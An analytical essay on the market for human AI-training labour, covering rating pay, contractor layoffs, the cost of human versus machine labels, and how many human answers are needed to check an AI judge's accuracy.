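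Suppose a developer pays a bereavement counsellor to write a rubric for condolence notes to colleagues. The rubric says a note should name the person who died, avoid telling the colleague how to feel, and stay under 80 words. An AI judge can then use it to score ten thousand drafts without another human label. The counsellor's experience supports the first two rules, but the third is largely a guess about what strangers like. That guess can be wrong in the same way as a hired rater's label, and the judge will apply the mistake to every draft it scores.

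Ordinary rating has not disappeared, though. One worker in the Verge investigation took a Mercor job assessing a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom were apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable, which the users could have judged themselves. A recent advertisement sought experts in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain the jokes in clear, logical language. That job also requires workers to judge other people's tastes.

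Google was early in the move towards credentials. It started building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees in 2023, according to Goreja (2025). Scale AI now claims a pool of more than 700,000 people with degrees.

### Revenue, hours and pay

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment platform and switched to training data when AI developers kept asking it for experts. The Information reported, based on a financial document, that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (relayed in 茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% came from AI developers. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

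By June, Mercor's sales before those payments had reached an annual rate of about $2 billion. Bianet puts that rate four months earlier at $760 million, while Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* implies $1 billion. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

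Its rivals are large too. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports annualized revenue of more than $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1, which was at $100 million eight months earlier. Dagens PS puts Surge AI's revenue above $1 billion.

Headcounts make the workforce look bigger than it is. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, reports that Mercor pays them more than $4 million a day, or about $930 a week each. At Mercor's advertised average of $111 an hour, that would cover a little over eight hours' work per person, equivalent to roughly 6,300 full-time jobs in total. The estimate is rough because the average advertised rate may differ from the average rate for hours actually worked.

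Pay depends heavily on who is working and where. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a Kenyan who earned about $230 a month working night shifts on Meta's AI products, or about $1.30 an hour if she worked five eight-hour shifts a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median of $15 an hour. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* describes Surge AI jobs for venture capital partners that pay up to $1,000 an hour.

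| Work | Pay per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, median | $15 | Survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's figures, in Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's summary of job sites, in Dagens PS |
| General tasks at Mercor, such as reviewing AI search results | about $50 | Al Bayan |
| Licensed professionals | $75–200 | Mercor's figures, in Dagens PS |
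| Mercor's average | $105–125 | Company claims, in Al Bayan and Dagens PS |

Advertised rates can also overstate what workers earn for their time. Two thirds of the workers in the American survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

These revenue totals don't separate preference labels from rubrics, recorded speech or simulated businesses. Mercor's booming sales therefore don't show whether the market for people who choose the better of two condolence notes is growing or shrinking.

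### Job cuts and their causes

In September 2025, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 data annotators, according to a Business Insider report cited in Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) reports that the team's Slack channel shrank within hours from more than 1,500 members to just above 1,000. xAI told staff it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors and said publicly it would expand its specialist team tenfold.

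The generalists had duties besides rating, such as annotating videos, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, so the layoffs may not reflect a decline in bulk rating. In its email, xAI called the change a "strategic pivot" but didn't say whether a model had taken over any of the work. The boom in hiring specialists was also brief. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that xAI had stopped recruiting them by June 2026, after a drive that included comedians. A few days later, its data team still had hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

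More than 200 contractors who rated, rewrote and tested answers from Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, most of them at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, according to Goreja, citing WIRED. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* says that internal documents seen by WIRED described efforts to automate the rating using data from the human raters. But at least two of the workers complained to the US labour board that GlobalLogic had dismissed them for organising and speaking up. The documents are evidence of an attempt to automate the rating, but they don't establish that it worked or that it caused the layoffs.

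In the American survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, but few of them are able to know what their clients do with the data.

The largest of the recent cuts came on 16 April 2026, when the outsourcing firm Sama announced that it was making more than 1,000 people in Nairobi redundant after Meta gave notice to end its contract. Arends' interviewee says managers blamed a Swedish newspaper's February exposé about intimate recordings captured by Meta's camera glasses. She says Meta emptied the workers' task queues around midnight on the day the exposé appeared. Sama cited only compliance with Kenyan employment law. Nobody in this account claims that a machine took over the work, so the redundancies shouldn't count as evidence of automation.

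Scale AI also lost business because several of Meta's rivals stopped using it after Meta bought nearly half of the company in 2025, according to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*. Scale cut 14% of its staff about a month after the deal. In late 2026 it cut dozens more from the team that serves leading AI developers, citing those developers' changing needs. Forbes still expected Scale's revenue to exceed $1 billion for the year, helped by contracts with other businesses and government agencies.

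Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic had found many of its early raters, closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. Amazon said only that it had made the decision "following an assessment" and did not mention AI, according to SentiSense's *Amazon is shutting Mechanical Turk on September 30 after 21 years*. Amazon also stopped accepting new customers for two related services for labelling data and reviewing machine output, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Customers may have moved to newer platforms, so the closure does not necessarily mean the end of cheap crowd labelling.

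Annotators sometimes lose work to other people. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reports that Meta drafted elite engineers from a 6,500-person unit to label data, which infuriated them. Annotators can also lose most of their hours while a project grows. One of Bianet's interviewees said that her client tripled the number of people on a project and cut the time allowed for each task. Her paid hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks.

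### What a buyer of forecasts gets for a dollar

Because the cuts have so many causes, it helps to ask what a sensible buyer would do. Take a developer who wants to know which of two condolence notes is more popular with users, when opinion is fairly evenly divided. If a label is right with probability $a$ whichever note the user prefers, and mistakes are independent, it is worth about $(2a-1)^2$ as much as an answer from a randomly chosen user. A label that costs $c$ dollars therefore buys the information in one user's answer for about

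$$\frac{c}{(2a-1)^2}$$

dollars. At $a = 0.5$ the labeller is guessing and no number of labels will help. The prices below are close to those that Lambert gives for human and machine labels, and the accuracies are invented:

| Labeller | Price per label | Accuracy | Cost of the information in one user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired rater | $1.00 | 70% | $6.25 |
| Better model | $0.01 | 80% | $0.03 |
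| Worse model | $0.01 | 60% | $0.25 |

Even the worse model gives the developer 25 times as much information per dollar. On these numbers, a machine could take over most of the work without forecasting better than people.

But the calculation assumes independent mistakes, and a model that overrates long answers will do so in every label. A developer using such a model has a reason to pay for human labels, as long as the raters don't overrate length too. So people can keep bulk forecasting work where they know something about users that the model consistently misses, but slightly better average accuracy doesn't justify paying a hundred times as much.

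Once the model is both cheaper and more accurate than the raters, they are worth paying only if they can correct it, which is expensive. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, each rater is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When a single rater disagrees with the model, the model is still more likely to be right (24% of all cases, against 14% for the rater), so the rater's label never changes the decision and has no value.

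Two raters both disagree with the model on 17% of items. The raters are right on 9.8% of all items and the model on 7.2%, so following the raters in these cases raises accuracy by 2.6 points, to 82.6%. If the developer asks a second rater only when the first disagrees with the model, it pays for an average of 1.38 labels per item. At a dollar per label, each additional correct label costs about $53. A hospital might pay this for an important decision, but a company tuning its chatbot's condolence notes probably wouldn't, especially since it could ask some users instead.

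If raters share some of the model's mistakes, they are worth even less for correcting its labels. Their work is more valuable if the model can identify its doubtful labels, because the developer can then send them only those.

### How many labels a check needs

All of this depends on knowing how accurate the model is, which takes a gold set, here from a random sample of users. If the model is right a share $p$ of the time on $n$ pairs, the margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about

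$$2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,600 pairs and an accuracy near 80%, the formula gives $2\sqrt{0.16/1600}$, or 0.02, so the developer knows the model's accuracy to within about two percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of items the model will label, so the same 1,600 pairs are enough for a hundred thousand items or a billion, provided that the sample resembles them.

Checking machine labels is unlikely to replace the labelling work that people lose. Paying people a dollar per item to label a billion items would cost a billion dollars, while checking a machine that labels them takes only 1,600 answers.

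But an overall accuracy figure can hide poor accuracy for small groups. If speakers of Swahili make up 1% of users, a random sample of 1,600 pairs will contain about 16 from them, enough to measure accuracy only to within 20 points. The model's accuracy for them could be close to chance without anyone noticing. A developer that wants the two-point margin for each of fifty languages or groups of users needs 1,600 pairs from each, or 80,000 in total. A one-point margin would take four times as many.

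The developer also has to repeat the exercise, because tastes change and a new chatbot writes answers unlike those in the old pairs. Reusing a gold set makes it less reliable too, because a developer that keeps choosing prompts by their score on the same pairs will eventually pick ones that happen to suit those pairs. Microsoft had to build harder sets as its labellers improved.

Repeating all 80,000 pairs every month would mean 960,000 a year. At five minutes a pair, that is 80,000 hours, or about 40 full-time jobs. At $10 a pair, each monthly round would cost $800,000, a fifth of what Mercor says it pays out in a day. A large developer can easily afford this. A small one labeling only 100,000 items would need almost as many human answers for the check as for labeling every item by hand, so it will probably settle for fewer groups or wider margins of error.

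The check needs answers from the people the drafts are for, so the 40 jobs are also not really jobs for hired raters. A developer learns more about users from 80,000 users who each compare one pair than from 40 employees who each compare 2,000. The formula treats the answers as independent, but the employees have only 40 sets of tastes, so it would make their result look much more precise than it is. Users' answers also contain errors. If a tenth of them are careless slips, a model that is right 80% of the time will seem right only 74% of the time.

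### Six kinds of rating work

The forecast reading applies to some of what annotators do and not to the rest:

| Work | Does better machine forecasting threaten it? | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting strangers' tastes | Yes | AI judges, reward models, the users themselves |
| Reporting one's own taste for pay | No | Users, for nothing |
| Verifying facts | No, though machines may learn the facts | Programs that run tests, models with access to sources |
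| Stating a developer's policy | Not the decision, but its application to new cases | Employees decide, AI judges apply |
| Auditing machine labels | Partly | Users for the verdicts, staff or outside firms for the analysis |
| Representing a public | No | Citizens chosen by lot, public bodies |

Work in the first row is safest where models are least accurate, such as in a language with little text online or among people whose tastes change quickly. The advertisement for an expert in teenage humour may be an example, since a model trained on years of old posts could easily be wrong about what teenagers find funny now. Employers could still replace that expert, most obviously with teenagers.

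The argument doesn't apply to paying people for their own tastes, but companies can also get those ratings from users for free. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in 2025, and if one in ten thousand of them answered one question a week about which of two answers they preferred, OpenAI would get 50,000 first-party labels a week without paying anybody. With a paid panel, though, a company can choose people who match its users, ask them the same question twice, and show them a model it isn't ready to release. The panelists do have to need help with what they ask about, because someone who invents a bereaved colleague to fill a shift is close to guessing other people's tastes, as a hired rater does.

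The argument doesn't apply to verifying facts, because facts don't depend on anyone's taste. The risk to this work is that models learn the facts, and the way companies pay for it suggests they know this. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, at an advertised $50 an hour. If the model solved a problem quickly, he earned nothing for writing it. Half of his tasks were reviewing other people's problems, at $25 an hour.

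So this kind of expert is paid only for work at the limit of what models can do, and that limit rises as models improve. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI, told reporters that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve within two years and then sees the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. A speech and language consultant quoted by Al Bayan said the model needed her corrections much less after a few weeks.

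Only a few people have the authority to set a developer's policy, and outside contractors aren't among them. Applying the policy to new answers again means forecasting those people's judgments, and contractors could lose that work to a model.

Auditing is the most misleading of the six tasks, because it sounds like work that will always need people. When the question is what users like, the auditor has to compare the model's labels with what users said. An auditor who only reads the labels and marks the ones that look wrong is another hired rater, and may be less accurate than the model. The skilled part is deciding which users to ask, finding the groups for which the model does badly, and working out why. Microsoft's specialists do something similar when Bing's labeller and its assessors increasingly disagree.

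People hired to audit models may also use chatbots to do the work. A retail expert in the Verge investigation had to write requests that would defeat a model, in a time limit that fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write them, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. All the data companies forbid this. If auditors do the same, a developer who pays for an independent check may get the opinion of a similar model that makes some of the same mistakes.

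Forecasting is least likely to replace raters who represent a public, but that work is hard to turn into a career. A panel chosen by lot has to be redrawn periodically, and someone who represents the public full time for an AI company soon stops being a typical member of the public. The closest existing arrangement is jury service, which pays people for a few days.

### Whether demand will last

Cheaper labels could increase the total that developers use, and some of the additional work might go to people. Let $V$ be the number of labels a developer wants and $s$ the share it gets from people, so that people supply

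$$H = sV$$

labels. A developer that moves from all-human labelling to sending people only the hardest tenth cuts $s$ from 1 to 0.1. The number of human labels stays the same only if total use grows tenfold. That is quite possible when the price falls from a dollar to a cent. If $s$ falls to one in a thousand, use has to grow a thousandfold, and if people do only the fixed-size checks described above, $H$ doesn't grow with $V$ at all.

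Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, according to PYMNTS. He has also said, Dagens PS reports, that developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. Such a shortage could exist even though some annotators report refreshing their screens in the hope of a task, because doctors can be scarce while writers are plentiful. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts only 208 of 923 American occupations as covered by AI benchmarks, meaning that there are at least five test questions on one of the occupation's tasks. Mercor sells tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and some occupations may lack a benchmark because no developer wants to pay for one. New buyers may also appear, since Mercor hopes to find customers among Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor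 Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Opponents of this view say the work destroys its own market. circe calls data labelling "work that eats itself", because once a model has learned a skill, it no longer needs people to demonstrate it and can produce more examples cheaply. Arno Solin, a machine learning professor at Aalto University, said he wouldn't recommend data labelling as a career, according to Dagens PS. Nearly every worker interviewed for the Verge investigation reported that requirements rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as a project went on. This could be because the model was learning, but a large supply of unemployed professionals would have the same effect.

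Both sides can be right for a while, because demand for one skill can end while demand for the next grows. Mercor's revenue could keep rising even if no contractor's specialism stayed in demand for more than a few months. But this is little help to people who forecast tastes. Models have yet to learn the skills of many professions, whereas knowing roughly what strangers like in a chatbot's answer is one general skill, and developers have been collecting labels for it since before ChatGPT.

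The companies that sell human labels also have reasons to use fewer people. Mercor's gross margin was about 33% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with most of the rest going to contractors, and it expects a margin of 56% by 2030. Micro1 makes gross margins of 80% to 90% on ready-made data that it can sell to several customers, according to Inc. Russia, and is moving towards data that software generates without human involvement, such as descriptions of videos. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs simulated software in which a model learns by completing tasks. Some researchers think such simulations could replace human feedback in certain settings. There is still new work for generalists, but it may not involve judging anything. Micro1, for example, pays hundreds of people to record themselves handling objects at home for robot training.

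Machine labels will still need independent checks, and data companies argue that buyers need human judgment that other models haven't contaminated. Models trained on the output of other models can deteriorate, a problem researchers call *model collapse*. That is a good reason to keep some human data, but a weaker reason to hire raters for preference labels, because chatbot companies have a constant supply of reactions from users.

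A regulator or a cautious business customer could also insist on human involvement, however accurate the machines were. The number of jobs this saved would depend on the wording of the requirement. If a model had to be tested against a sample of affected people, there would be demand for first-party labels and for someone to analyse them. Requiring a person to approve every machine label would keep many more raters employed, but a rater with a few seconds per label and a target to meet would probably approve almost anything the machine proposed.
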